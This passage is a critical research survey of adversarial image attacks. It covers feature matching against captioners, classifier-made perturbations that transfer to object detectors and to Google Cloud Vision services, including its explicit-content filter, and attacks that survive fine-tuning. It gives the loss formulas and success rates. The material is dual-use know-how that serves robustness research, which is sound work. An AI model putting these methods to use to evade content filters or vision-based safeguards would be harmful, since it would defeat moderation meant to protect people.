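Leaving out the head made the attack less successful and much more visible. On Show and Tell, the changes were more than 25 times as large as those of Show-and-Fool, although Chaturvedi and Garain describe their changes as minimal. They explain that an attacker with the whole model can also exploit weaknesses in the decoder and can stop as soon as the right output appears. Feature matching also has to reproduce features that the head may ignore. Still, some of the noise was probably avoidable, because the formula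 above does not penalise a large δ.

On N2NMN, a single altered picture works for every question about it, whereas the attack by Xu, Chen and colleagues must be rerun for each question. The time saved was modest on Chaturvedi and Garain's own data, although they call it a huge advantage. With about 5.2 questions per picture, the question-by-question attack would take about 46 seconds, against 36.5. The full Mimic and Fool attack takes about 146 seconds, so it would save time only beyond 16 questions per picture. Feature matching also works without knowing the question in advance, which seems more useful to an attacker than the time saved.

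In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) showed that feature matching with small changes also works on ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers. They could bring a picture's features close to those of an unrelated picture while it looked almost unchanged. On networks they had trained to resist adversarial images, they could match the features closely only by making the picture resemble the target. The weakness therefore depends on how a network was trained as well as on how much information it discards.

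### A network that discards nothing

The attack may work because extractors discard information, so Chaturvedi and Garain tested it on i-RevNet, an ImageNet classifier whose features keep all the information in the picture. It turns the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture into 3072 × 7 × 7 features, which is the same number of values, and no two pictures have the same features.

They chose 100 correctly classified ImageNet pictures from 41 categories and a starting picture from another category. This time they limited how much any pixel value could change. The altered starting picture was classified as the category of the picture it imitated in 86% of cases with a limit of 2 levels out of 255, 99% with a limit of 5 and 100% with a limit of 10.

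An invertible network never gives two different images identical features, but it can give them nearly identical ones. Suppose a network turns two pixel values (a, b) into the features (a, b/1000). Multiplying the second feature by 1000 recovers the pixels exactly. Yet the pictures (3, 0) and (3, 200), which look quite different, have features only 0.2 apart. A head that responds smoothly to its input will produce almost the same output for both.

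Chaturvedi and Garain conclude that invertibility is not enough to protect a system from feature matching. This clearly holds for the classifier, but they didn't build a captioner on i-RevNet. They counted matching categories, and a category is easier to match than a caption. In the toy example with dogs and cats, the classifier already output "cat" at a point where the captioner still described a dog. The rates above therefore don't estimate how often a captioner built on i-RevNet would repeat the original caption.

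### Whose weights the attacker needs

Chaturvedi and Garain call Mimic and Fool a grey-box attack, but for the two captioners this is true only in a narrow sense. They downloaded copies of Show and Tell and of Show, Attend and Tell with fine-tuned extractors, and the attack used the fine-tuned weights. An attacker can normally get such weights only from the finished captioner, which also contains the decoder. With both, the attacker could run Show-and-Fool, which was more successful and made far less visible changes to the image. If the captioner were private, the attacker would have neither the weights nor the decoder.

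The attack on N2NMN is a better example of a grey-box attack, because N2NMN's frozen ResNet-152 has the same weights as a public classifier. Chaturvedi and Garain argue that the attack can also work as a black-box attack on such systems, because if the attacker prepares a picture for each of the few common extractors, one of them would be "bound to fool the model". That is too confident, since the attack on N2NMN failed for 13% of the questions even with the right extractor. The attacker would also have to guess which layer the builder used and the input size, which for N2NMN is 448 × 448 pixels, twice the width and height that VGG16 takes. But each has only a few common options, and nothing else about the extractor is secret.

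In all three tests the attacker had the correct weights, and a short answer is easier to reproduce than a whole caption, so the higher success rate on N2NMN doesn't show that frozen extractors are easier to attack. Chaturvedi and Garain mention that success fell when they used the original public weights instead of the fine-tuned ones, but they give no figures.

A fine-tuned extractor is sometimes public. In *I See Dead People*, Lapid and Sipper (2023) attacked ViT-GPT2, a captioner that anyone can download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They used only its image encoder, a transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Their targeted attack alters a picture so that the encoder's output points in the same direction as its output for a target picture. They also submitted altered pictures to Hugging Face's hosted copy of the captioner and report that it produced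 the same captions as their own copy, though they give examples but no success rate. The attack presumably worked because the service used the weights they had downloaded, so they could have used the decoder too. They left it out mainly to save computation.

### Generating the perturbation

Aafaq and colleagues also match features, but they train a second network, the generator, to produce the perturbation. They draw 100 random numbers once and keep them fixed. The generator G turns these numbers into a pattern the size of a picture, which they multiply by a scale ε and add to the source picture. They pass the result and a target picture through the captioner's extractor, cut off at a chosen hidden layer, and measure the distance between the two sets of features:

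‖ f(clip(source + ε · G)) − f(target) ‖²

The gradient of this distance shows how to improve the altered picture. Subtracting the source picture from the improved version leaves an improved perturbation G′, and the generator's own loss pulls its output towards that:

generator loss = −Σₖ Gₖ log G′ₖ

The sum is over pixel values. Perturbations can be negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm, so the team presumably rescaled the perturbations first.

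The paper describes the design as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator usually competes with a discriminator that learns to tell its output from real data. Here the "discriminator" is a pretrained image classifier without its top layers, used to measure distances between features. The method is therefore closer to Mimic and Fool than the GAN label suggests.

Aafaq and colleagues say they trained a generator on all the training pictures of one class, with a single random picture from another class as the target, and tested it on validation pictures of the first class. The generator doesn't take the source picture as input, so taken literally, this would give every picture in the class the same perturbation. That would be a stronger result than an attack tailored to each picture, because the attacker could prepare the perturbation before seeing the picture. But they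 don't present it as a universal perturbation, and their description leaves some doubt about whether they retrained the generator for individual pictures.

### Results of the generated attack

The table shows how often the altered picture received the same caption as the target picture, and how often the two captions had a METEOR score above 0.15. Pixel values run from −1 to 1.

| ε | Show and Tell, exact | Show and Tell, METEOR above 0.15 | Show, Attend and Tell, exact | Show, Attend and Tell, METEOR above 0.15 |
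|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31.9% | 71.3% | 39.3% | 74.6% |
| 0.1 | 47.7% | 79.2% | 49.7% | 82.3% |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 84.6% | 57.2% | 88.4% |
| 0.3 | 64.1% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 95.3% |

The exact matches are better evidence than captions that only pass a METEOR threshold of 0.15, because some unrelated captions would probably pass it too. In the transfer tests by Chen and colleagues, captions that had little to do with the original scene averaged a METEOR score of about 0.11 against the original caption.

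At the highest setting, the successful perturbations on Show and Tell were small, with a mean l2 norm of 6.56. If the team measured it on the −1 to 1 scale, the typical change was less than two levels out of 255, about a tenth of the change in One Image Many Outputs. The rate of exact captions was also somewhat higher than in that paper. Although the two attacks used different targets and different copies of the captioner, the comparison suggests that feature matching doesn't require visible noise.

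When Xu, Wu and colleagues attacked through the decoder, they produced complete target captions in about 99% of cases on Show, Attend and Tell but fewer than half on Show and Tell. Feature matching did better on Show, Attend and Tell by about seven points at the smallest ε and by less than three at the other settings, even though the perturbations on that model were larger. Aafaq and colleagues suggest that Show and Tell had been hard to attack because of how gradients pass through its decoder. Their results fit that explanation, since their attack never computes those gradients.

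They also ran the attack on two plain captioners of their own and scored the captions on the whole validation set, to measure how much the attack damages captions even when it misses its target. With a 512-unit LSTM, BLEU-4 fell from 22.9 on clean images to 9.9 at the smallest ε and 5.8 at the largest. With 2048 units, the drop was similar, from 19.6 to 7.6 and 5.1. Most of the damage occurred at the smallest ε, whereas exact control kept improving as ε grew.

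An attacker who matches features chooses a target picture but can't control how the captioner describes it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ask, Attend, Attack* that an attacker who wants a particular sentence can generate a picture from it and match the picture's features perfectly, yet the captioner may describe some other detail. Their attack avoids this problem by repeatedly querying the captioner and keeping the changes that bring its caption closer to the sentence. It is slower, taking 151 seconds in their example compared with 29 for Lapid and Sipper's method, but it doesn't need the target's weights.

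### Hidden features against the classifier's label

Aafaq and colleagues compare their feature-matching attack with the classifier attacks that Chen and colleagues had tried on Show and Tell. Those attacks put a word related to the target label into the caption in 22.4% or 34.5% of cases. In the comparison, feature matching met a stricter test, reproducing the whole caption, in 66.7% of cases. However, the detailed results give that figure for the other captioner and 64.1% for Show and Tell.

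Aafaq and colleagues credit the choice of layer, which is plausible. A classifier attack has to move the features only far enough to change the label, while feature matching is meant to reproduce everything the decoder receives. The choice of target also helps, because the model can already produce a caption for the target picture, whereas a target label may name something that never appears in Show and Tell's captions.

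However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer. Chen and colleagues most likely computed their attacks on the public Inception-v3 and tested them on a captioner with fine-tuned weights. Aafaq and colleagues write that in captioning models "the CNN is not trained", which suggests that their captioners used frozen extractors. If so, they tested their perturbations on the same weights they used to compute them, and this difference from the earlier attacks could account for some of the improvement.

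### Trying another extractor

Chaturvedi and Garain took the 1,000 pictures they had made from the tray of food to attack Show and Tell, and tested them on Show, Attend and Tell, which uses VGG16 instead of Inception-v3. It produced only 15 different captions, all of which suited the tray. When they gave Show and Tell the 1,000 pictures made to attack Show, Attend and Tell, only 32 got a caption that didn't suit the tray. So even an untargeted attack would have failed almost every time, although the changes to the pictures were large.

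Attacks that use the decoder did no better in this test. Show, Attend and Tell gave 11 different captions to Show-and-Fool pictures made for Show and Tell, and again all of them fit the tray. Chaturvedi and Garain note that Chen and colleagues reported more successful transfer between captioners with the same extractor design. The two captioners in the new test also take pictures at different sizes, 299 and 224 pixels across, so resizing may have weakened the perturbations.

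Aafaq and colleagues call their attack highly transferable, but they report no test in which the perturbation came from one extractor and the captioner used another. They criticise earlier attacks for having to start again when the captioner's visual model is replaced, yet their own generator depends on that model just as much. The method does allow a change of decoder. They also describe their work as the first to attack captioning through the visual encoder alone, although Chaturvedi and Garain had done so two years earlier. The same five researchers returned to the subject in a journal paper, *Language Model Agnostic Gray-Box Adversarial Attack on Image Captioning* (Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023).

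*Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also attacks the encoder. According to Zeng and colleagues, it trains a generator to disrupt the encoder's features rather than steer them towards a target.

Zeng and colleagues later measured how well Lapid and Sipper's targeted attack works when the attacker has the wrong encoder. They ran it once with the captioner's own encoder and once with the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The table gives the METEOR score between the resulting caption and the target sentence when the attack changes each pixel value by 25 on average.

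| Captioner | Clean picture | Its own encoder | CLIP's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-GPT2 | .201 | .414 | .206 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | .210 | .382 | .211 |

With CLIP's encoder, the attack brought the captions no closer to the target than leaving the image unchanged did. A more elaborate attack that also queries the captioner did barely better, scoring .221 and .219. Zeng and colleagues were promoting a competing black-box attack and tried only one substitute encoder, which was trained very differently from an ImageNet classifier. A substitute trained more like the captioner's encoder might have done better.

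## From 2019: perturbations made on classifiers against unknown detectors

Pictures altered to attack one captioner had almost no effect on a captioner with a different feature extractor. Attacks transferred much more easily to object detectors. From 2019, several groups altered pictures using only a public classifier, and these pictures removed much or nearly all of the accuracy of detectors built on other networks. These attacks were untargeted, which is easier than making a captioner produce a chosen word.

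### Flattening a feature map

In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) proposed an attack that needs no label, target picture or access to the detector. (This is not the group that tested adversarial stop signs.) Objects in a photograph become unrecognizable if its contrast is lowered far enough, and the team expected the same to be true of a feature map inside a network.

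The attacker runs the picture through a public classifier as far as a middle layer. That layer outputs n numbers, a₁ to aₙ, with mean ā. The attacker computes their standard deviation,

g = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) )

and takes gradient steps on the picture to make g smaller, clipping each pixel value to within 16 of 255 levels of its original. As Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) note in the first version of the work, the attack would be complete when every number in the map was the same.

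None of this involves a detector. The attack relies on the hypothesis that the lower layers of most vision networks respond to similar simple patterns, whatever the task, so a picture that looks featureless to one network should look featureless to others.

### What flattening does to the scores

Lu, Jia and colleagues support the attack with a simplified model in which the scores are a linear function of the features, y = Wa. A step that lowers the standard deviation moves every feature some fraction s of the way towards the mean. If w_c is the row of weights for the correct class c, its score changes by

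Δy_c = −s (n − 1) · Cov(w_c, a)

apart from a constant that they write differently. They argue that the score of a correctly classified picture is high because w_c and a are aligned, so the covariance is positive and the score has to fall.

This argument has a gap because a high score doesn't guarantee a positive covariance. For example, the features (3, 1) and the weights (1, 3) give a score of 6, but flattening the features to (2, 2) raises the score to 8. In a trained network with thousands of features, the covariance is probably positive for most correct classes, but this needs to be measured because the algebra alone can't establish it.

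A larger problem is that the same step changes the scores of all the other classes too:

yᵢ′ = (1 − s) · yᵢ + s · ā · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

Every score moves the same fraction of the way towards the value it would have for a completely flat map. If each class's weights add up to the same total, all the scores approach a single value and the gaps between them shrink in proportion, so the correct class stays in front until the map is completely flat. If the totals differ, the ranking can change, but the argument gives no reason to expect it to change early. Under this model, then, a loss of confidence should be more likely than a wrong label.

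A loss of confidence is enough to make a detector miss objects. Suppose a detector chooses between 81 options, COCO's 80 kinds of object plus "background". For a region containing a dog, it gives "dog" a score of 8 and everything else 0, which the softmax turns into a 97% probability for "dog". Lowering the "dog" score to 4 reduces that probability to 41%, and lowering it to 2 reduces it to 8%. "Dog" is still the top answer each time, so a classifier would keep the same label, but a detector that discards boxes below 50% confidence would report the dog only in the clean picture.

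Confidence also matters in an earlier step. Faster R-CNN's region proposal step keeps the boxes most likely to contain an object, and on a nearly flat feature map a dog and a patch of bare wall get similar scores. This second effect may matter more for mAP, which depends on the order of the boxes. If all boxes lost confidence equally and none fell below the cutoff, mAP would stay the same.

Lu, Jia and colleagues' examples in the supplement to the 2020 version fit this account. Detections mostly vanish, and small objects are affected most. The paper doesn't give separate counts of missed and mislabelled objects, which would have tested the prediction properly.

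They also tried lowering the standard deviation of only the largest fifth of the numbers in the map. With VGG16 as the surrogate, this left a Faster R-CNN detector with 18.1 mAP, compared with 2.9 when they flattened the whole map. Making the strongest responses equal to each other preserves their useful contrast with the weak ones. In another variant, they changed the picture only around the strongest responses, in a box half the picture's height and half its width. Faster R-CNN fell to 3.2 mAP, almost as low as when they changed the whole picture.

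The linear model does not account for transfer, since W comes from the surrogate and the detector has different weights. It also omits the many nonlinear layers above the one under attack. Jia and colleagues therefore chose the layer by trial and error. On VGG16, attacking a middle layer worked best, reducing the single-pass detector RetinaNet to 18.3 mAP, compared with 31.8 for an early layer and 34.0 for a deep one. On ResNet-152, however, the deep layer did more damage than the middle layer to both detectors they tested (20.5 against 29.5 on RetinaNet, and 38.5 against 41.6 on YOLOv3). They still recommended middle layers for both networks, so their later results with ResNet-152 may understate how much damage attacks using that network can do.

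### Five detectors

Lu, Jia and colleagues made perturbations on VGG16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 and tested them on five public detectors trained on COCO. They compared dispersion reduction with four attacks on the classifier's output. One was projected gradient descent (PGD), essentially the iterative gradient attack. The other three add techniques meant to improve transfer, such as momentum from earlier steps, random resizing of the picture, and averaging the gradient over small shifts.

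Each cell of the table gives results for PGD, the strongest of the four classifier attacks and dispersion reduction, in that order, all run for 100 steps. The first three columns of results give mAP on 1,000 COCO pictures. Lu, Jia and colleagues report no clean mAP for these pictures, so the last column gives their results on ImageNet pictures. There they scored each detector against its own output on the clean picture, which means an unattacked picture scores 100.

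| Detector and extractor | VGG16 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 | VGG16, ImageNet pictures (clean = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 | 21.6 / 19.0 / 19.8 | 35.3 / 27.1 / 24.2 | 28.8 / 22.3 / 22.7 | 18.7 / 16.3 / 17.0 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 7.2 / 5.8 / 5.3 | 15.0 / 10.4 / 8.5 | 12.2 / 8.8 / 6.8 | 7.0 / 5.0 / 3.6 |
| SSD, MobileNet | 7.9 / 6.5 / 3.9 | 14.0 / 10.4 / 9.0 | 11.2 / 7.8 / 4.7 | 7.7 / 6.3 / 4.1 |
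| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 4.9 / 4.0 / 2.5 | 18.2 / 9.9 / 8.3 | 8.2 / 5.0 / 2.3 | 2.8 / 1.8 / 1.2 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 5.7 / 4.6 / 3.2 | 19.4 / 11.1 / 9.8 | 8.8 / 5.7 / 3.0 | 3.3 / 2.2 / 1.5 |

Dispersion reduction did the most damage in 25 of the 30 combinations of surrogate, detector and dataset (COCO or Pascal VOC). It lowered mAP to 12.8 on average, compared with 16.7 for the best classifier attack. But the 16.7 mixes runs of 100 steps with much weaker runs of 20. The classifier attack averages about 14.7 over the 100-step runs alone, so roughly half of dispersion reduction's advantage comes from including the 20-step runs. The paper also claims 52% lower mAP than the best rival, but by its own averages the difference is 23%.

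Dispersion reduction has a larger advantage when the attacker can take only a few steps. After 20 small steps on VGG16, it left Faster R-CNN at 2.9 mAP, while the classifier attacks left it between 6.4 and 9.7. Reducing the perturbation limit from 16 levels to 8 weakened every attack. At 8 levels, dispersion reduction left YOLOv3 at 31.5 mAP and the best classifier attack left it at 34.7.

PGD perturbations designed only to make VGG16 mislabel images reduced a Faster R-CNN detector built on ResNet-50 to 4.9 mAP, even though the detector has a different architecture and task. Lu, Jia and colleagues present their work as the first on cross-task attacks, but Xie and colleagues had already claimed that Dense Adversary Generation transfers across training sets, architectures and tasks. The effect was larger by 2019. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, perturbations transferred between VGG16 and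 ZFNet detectors lowered the target's score by only two or three points.

Most of that difference is probably due to the size of the perturbation. Dense Adversary Generation changed a typical pixel value by less than one level and ignored each proposal once its label was wrong. PGD could change every value by up to 16 levels and ran for 100 steps even if the label had already changed. The goal matters too. Chen and colleagues had found that at best a third of perturbations put a chosen object into a caption, whereas an attack on a detector can succeed by causing any kind of error.

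### A second measurement of dispersion reduction

Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, ran the released code for dispersion reduction on nine detectors and got much weaker results. They also reported scores on unperturbed pictures, which makes the damage easier to judge. Their pictures were 224 × 224 pixels, the input size of most ImageNet classifiers, and the small size alone lowered scores. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 scored 58 mAP on full-sized COCO pictures and 28 on the small ones, which dispersion reduction lowered to 17.

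That is a loss of about 40%, whereas the figures of Lu, Jia and colleagues suggest that the same type of detector lost nearly all its accuracy. The detectors also rank differently. YOLOv3 was the most robust in the original tests, but in the new ones its accuracy fell by two thirds, from 18 to 6, while that of an SSD built on ResNet-50 fell from 24 to 10.

Neither paper explains the disagreement. Li and colleagues used other implementations of the detectors, and their YOLOv3 had a MobileNet extractor instead of DarkNet-53. They don't name the classifier they computed the perturbations on. They were also promoting a competing attack, though they gave dispersion reduction 1,000 steps per picture. It seems safe to conclude that a perturbation made on a classifier can damage an unknown detector, but not to rely on a figure such as 2.5 mAP.

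A classifier takes pictures of a fixed size, while a detector may take larger ones, so the attacker has to either shrink the picture or stretch the perturbation. *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2020) trains a generator of universal perturbations, patterns that work on many pictures, and then resizes or tiles a pattern to fit the detector's input, which avoids shrinking the picture.

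### Which classifier to start from

The classifier attacks transferred better from VGG16 than from ResNet-152 in every case, even though the target detector was built on ResNet-50, so similarity between networks did not determine how well they transferred. Against Faster R-CNN on COCO, PGD reduced mAP to 4.9 with VGG16 as the surrogate and to 8.2 with ResNet-152, and the other three attacks gave the same order. With dispersion reduction, the two surrogates were about equal (2.5 and 2.3 mAP), and Inception-v3 was clearly the worst.

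Perturbations may not transfer better even when the classifier and the detector's feature extractor have exactly the same design. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) made perturbations on four classifiers and tested them on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 extractor. In one version of the attack, based on the Carlini-Wagner method, the pictures made on ResNet-50 caused fewer failures (including vanished labels, wrong labels and extra objects) than those made on the other three classifiers. The detector had COCO-trained weights, so its extractor probably matched the classifier in design but not in weights.

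Li and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked parts of detectors. They suggest that the shortcut connections in a ResNet, which let information skip layers, may make its gradients less useful against other networks, but acknowledge that this is a guess. VGG16 also differs from the other surrogates in its depth, accuracy and layer width, and nobody in these studies varied these properties one at a time.

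Using several surrogates at once helped little. Lu, Jia and colleagues combined all three and reduced Faster R-CNN to 2.5 mAP, no lower than with VGG16 alone. Xie and colleagues had gained several points by adding perturbations from two networks, but they started with weaker perturbations, which left more room for improvement.

### Google's private models

Lu, Jia and colleagues also attacked four Google Cloud Vision services, whose networks and training data are private. They altered 100 pictures for each service and used Google's output on the clean pictures as the correct answer, so every service started with a score of 100.

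| Service | Dispersion reduction on VGG16 | Momentum attack on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Image labels, accuracy | 23% | 41% |
| Objects, mAP | 32.9 | 42.6 |
| Explicit content, accuracy | 35% | 62% |
| Words read correctly | 4.1% | 15.9% |

Both attacks worked on systems the attacker knew nothing about, which is strong evidence that the transfer isn't limited to public detectors. The comparison between the attacks is less reliable, because an accuracy near 40% on 100 pictures has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the classifier attacks ran with their default settings, which had performed well below the best settings in the tests on public detectors. For objects, another classifier attack on VGG16 reached 36.5, close to dispersion reduction's 32.9.

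The damage to explicit-content filtering is the most practical of these results. Someone who posts banned pictures wants the filter to miss them and doesn't care which harmless label it assigns, so an untargeted attack is enough.

### Attacking the part that proposes regions

Li and colleagues thought a classifier was the wrong place to start, so their attack, TransRPN, uses a region proposal network, the part of Faster R-CNN that finds candidate boxes. They argued that other detectors contain something similar, since SSD and YOLO also predict boxes from a feature map in one pass. A region proposal network accepts images of any size, so the attacker doesn't have to shrink them.

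TransRPN takes the feature maps f₁, f₂ and f₃ at three depths of the network for the clean picture, and f₁′, f₂′ and f₃′ for the altered one. It then lowers their average cosine similarity:

loss = (1/3) Σᵢ (fᵢ · fᵢ′) / ( ‖fᵢ‖ ‖fᵢ′‖ )

This pushes the features away from their original values in any direction, without specifically reducing their contrast. As the paper describes it, the attack starts from the clean picture, where the similarity is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is exactly zero. It can begin only because of rounding errors, which the sign step would turn into full-sized changes, or because of a random start that the paper doesn't mention, but 20 steps are enough after that.

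The table gives mAP on 1,000 COCO pictures, with a budget of 15 levels.

| Picture | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG16 | SSD, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 47 | 58 | 41 | 42 | 40 |
| Random noise of the same size | 45 | 55 | 39 | 41 | 38 |
| Attack on proposals from VGG16 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 5 |
| Attack on proposals from ResNet-50 | 6 | 0 | 21 | 31 | 17 |

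Random noise of almost the same size as the perturbations lowered the detectors' scores by at most three points, so visible graininess can't explain the failures. Lu, Jia and colleagues did not report this control.

The results also complicate the earlier finding that the shared extractor matters most. The attack made on ResNet-50 lowered Faster R-CNN with VGG16 from 47 to 6 mAP, but it lowered SSD with ResNet-50 only from 42 to 31. Sharing the type of detector helped the attacker far more than sharing the design of the extractor. Resizing may have partly protected SSD, which usually shrinks its input to a small fixed size. In the test with 224 × 224 pictures, the attack did more damage to the same detector, lowering it from 24 to 5 mAP, although that test used VGG16 as the surrogate.

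Li and colleagues had previously attacked the output of the region proposal network. Disturbing the features instead transferred better to another detector. With all perturbations made on VGG16, lowering the confidence of correct proposals left Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 at 36 mAP, distorting the shapes of the boxes left it at 22, and disturbing the features left it at 2. All three attacks were about equally strong against the VGG16 detector itself, lowering it to 2 mAP or less.

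This is better evidence for feature attacks than the comparison between Dense Adversary Generation and the generator of Wei and colleagues, because those two attacks differed in many ways. An attack on the output can succeed by exploiting peculiarities of one head that don't exist in the next detector. Adding the confidence loss to the feature loss made the attack weaker, raising the ResNet-50 detector's score from 2 to 8.

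TransRPN was less effective than Wei and colleagues' generator on SSD300, the detector they had attacked. It reduced mAP to 26, while their generator reduced it to 20. Li and colleagues also report zero accuracy for a Mask R-CNN from Detectron2, which they call a real-world API. Detectron2 is an open-source library, so this was another public detector, not a private service like Google's.

TransRPN uses a region proposal network, which has already learned to find objects, so it doesn't measure how well an attack on a classifier transfers to detectors. However, anyone who can download VGG16 can also download a detector, which appears to be the stronger surrogate.

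### Generators trained against classifiers

Most of these attacks on classifiers compute a new perturbation for each picture, which takes tens or hundreds of gradient steps. Others do the optimization in advance by training a generator. Wei and colleagues trained theirs on a detector, but here the attacker trains it against a fixed classifier. Some generators learn to change the classifier's output, and others learn to push its middle-layer features away from those of the clean picture.

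Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022) tested five such generators on detectors in the supplement to *GAMA*. Their own method, GAMA, also uses CLIP's representations of images and text to guide training. The table gives the mAP of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 extractor, which scored 58.2 on clean COCO images. The perturbation budget was 10 levels.

| Generator | Trained to change | VGG19 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
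|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | Output | 34.7 | 18.7 | 30.8 |
| CDA | Output | 37.0 | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| TAP | Features | 13.0 | 16.7 | 18.1 |
| BIA | Features | 26.6 | 15.2 | 26.5 |
| GAMA | Features, with CLIP | 24.6 | 15.4 | 7.8 |

The three generators that target features did more damage than the two that target the output, whichever classifier the attacker used. That agrees with the results for TransRPN. However, the differences in the ResNet-152 column are small, and CDA's row for VGG19 seems to contain a copying error, since three of its four detector scores are identical to GAP's, shifted by one column.

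GAMA was the strongest attack with DenseNet-169, but with VGG19 it was well behind TAP, which reduced the average mAP over the four detectors to 11.3, compared with 18.7 for GAMA. The choice of layer may be one reason. Aich and colleagues choose the layer whose output has the same size as CLIP's, while TAP searches for the layer that works best. They consider that search impractical because the attacker would have to train a generator for each candidate layer, but the search may make the attack stronger.

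ResNet-152 was a better surrogate than VGG19 against this ResNet-50 detector for GAP, CDA, BIA and GAMA, and only TAP did best with VGG19. The advantage of VGG16 in the tests by Lu, Jia and colleagues might therefore depend on the type of attack as much as on the network.

DETR, a newer detector that uses a transformer to predict its boxes, was more accurate than Faster R-CNN on clean pictures, at 60.7 mAP, but scored lower under attack with all 15 combinations of generator and classifier. With GAMA trained on DenseNet-169, it fell to 3.7 mAP. Researchers were still refining these generators in 2026, but the further gains against detectors were mostly well below one point of mAP.

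Aich and colleagues trained the generators on COCO images and tested them on COCO detectors. The classifiers they attacked were probably also trained to label the objects in COCO scenes, since the rest of their work is about multi-label images. An ImageNet classifier would have less in common with the target detectors, so these scores probably somewhat overstate what an attacker with only that classifier could do.

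## 2022 to 2026: what fine-tuning does to an attack on the original weights

An attacker can download a feature extractor's public weights, but the finished system may contain a fine-tuned version that nobody outside has seen. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that fine-tuning weakens many attacks developed on the original weights, but that attacks targeting the layers nearest the pixels often still work. There is much less evidence about object detectors and almost none about captioners.

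A small perturbation δ moves the original features by roughly Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Fine-tuning replaces J with J′, so the same perturbation now moves the features by

J′δ = Jδ + (J′ − J)δ

The attack works as planned if the second term is small. The attacker can't compute that term without the fine-tuned weights, but can choose a perturbation that acts on the parts of the network least likely to change.

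### Aiming at the lowest layers

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, compared the weights of several networks before and after fine-tuning and found that higher layers changed more. They measured the total change in each layer, which may exaggerate the trend in a ResNet because its later layers contain many more weights. They found the same trend in a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches and combines information across them. This is better evidence because the transformer's blocks are all the same size. The usual explanation is that low layers respond to edges and textures, which are useful for almost any set of photographs.

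Ban and Dong therefore compute a universal perturbation, one pattern for all pictures, that makes the output of the first layer, f₁, as large as possible:

maximise over δ:  average over pictures x of ‖f₁(x + δ)‖²

The attacker needs ImageNet pictures but no labels or knowledge of the later task. The attack changes each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 levels. It raises the values in a feature map until the useful ones no longer stand out, whereas dispersion reduction, the attack of Lu, Jia and colleagues, flattens the map.

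The first layer also suits a universal perturbation δ, which is added unchanged to every image. A convolution with weights W is linear, so δ adds Wδ to the layer's output whatever the image shows. If fine-tuning barely changes W, it also barely changes the disturbance Wδ that enters the rest of the network.

Ban and Dong made two refinements. They added the second layer's output to the quantity being maximised, and they added random noise images with varying brightness and contrast so that the pattern wouldn't depend too closely on the statistics of ImageNet.

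### Ten classification tasks

They fine-tuned each network on ten classification datasets, including car models, pet breeds, textures and house numbers, and added the perturbation to the test pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the fine-tuned classifiers got wrong, averaged over the ten datasets. "Best older attack" is whichever of eight earlier methods caused the most errors in that network.

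| Extractor and pretraining | Every pixel value raised by 0.05 | Dispersion reduction | Best older attack | Ban and Dong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, SimCLRv2 | 13.0 | 42.6 | 59.3 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 13.8 | 48.3 | 69.3 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo | not reported | 44.9 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | not reported | 77.9 | 89.1 | 93.6 |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 12.5 | 27.0 | 77.7 | 95.3 |

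The SimCLRv2, MoCo and MAE extractors were trained on ImageNet pictures without labels, and CLIP was trained on pictures paired with text, so none of them began as an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

The percentages include mistakes that the classifiers would have made anyway. On the three networks with a control, raising every pixel value by the full budget produced error rates of only 12 to 14%, so ordinary mistakes account for little of the damage there. But a uniform change in brightness is a very mild disturbance, and random noise of the same size would have been a better control. Ban and Dong also ran each experiment only once and reported the best of four stopping points, though an attacker couldn't tell which was best without access to the finished classifier.

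Error rates varied so much between tasks that an attacker who doesn't know the task can't rely on the averages. On the ResNet-101, the perturbation raised the error to 95% for pet breeds but only 11% for house numbers. The error was 90% on STL10 and 15% on CIFAR-10, although these two datasets have nearly the same ten categories. The vision transformer misclassified about 99% of the pictures in both.

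### A strong attack on the original network can be a weak one later

The next table compares attacks on the ResNet-101 before and after fine-tuning. The middle column gives the error on ImageNet with the original weights, and the last gives the average error on the ten tasks after fine-tuning. The table shows Ban and Dong's attack without either refinement.

| Attack | Original network, ImageNet | Fine-tuned networks, ten tasks |
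|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation against the label, with momentum | 94.6% | 59.4% |
| Universal perturbation against the label | 88.1% | 43.9% |
| Dispersion reduction | 41.1% | 42.6% |
| Ban and Dong, first layer only | 37.4% | 66.9% |

The attacks that did best against the original classifier lost much of their effect. Ban and Dong's attack was the weakest of the four on ImageNet but the strongest after fine-tuning. The pictures and categories changed along with the weights, so the loss can't all be attributed to fine-tuning. Still, an attacker who picked the most successful of the four on the public classifier would have missed the one that worked best after fine-tuning.

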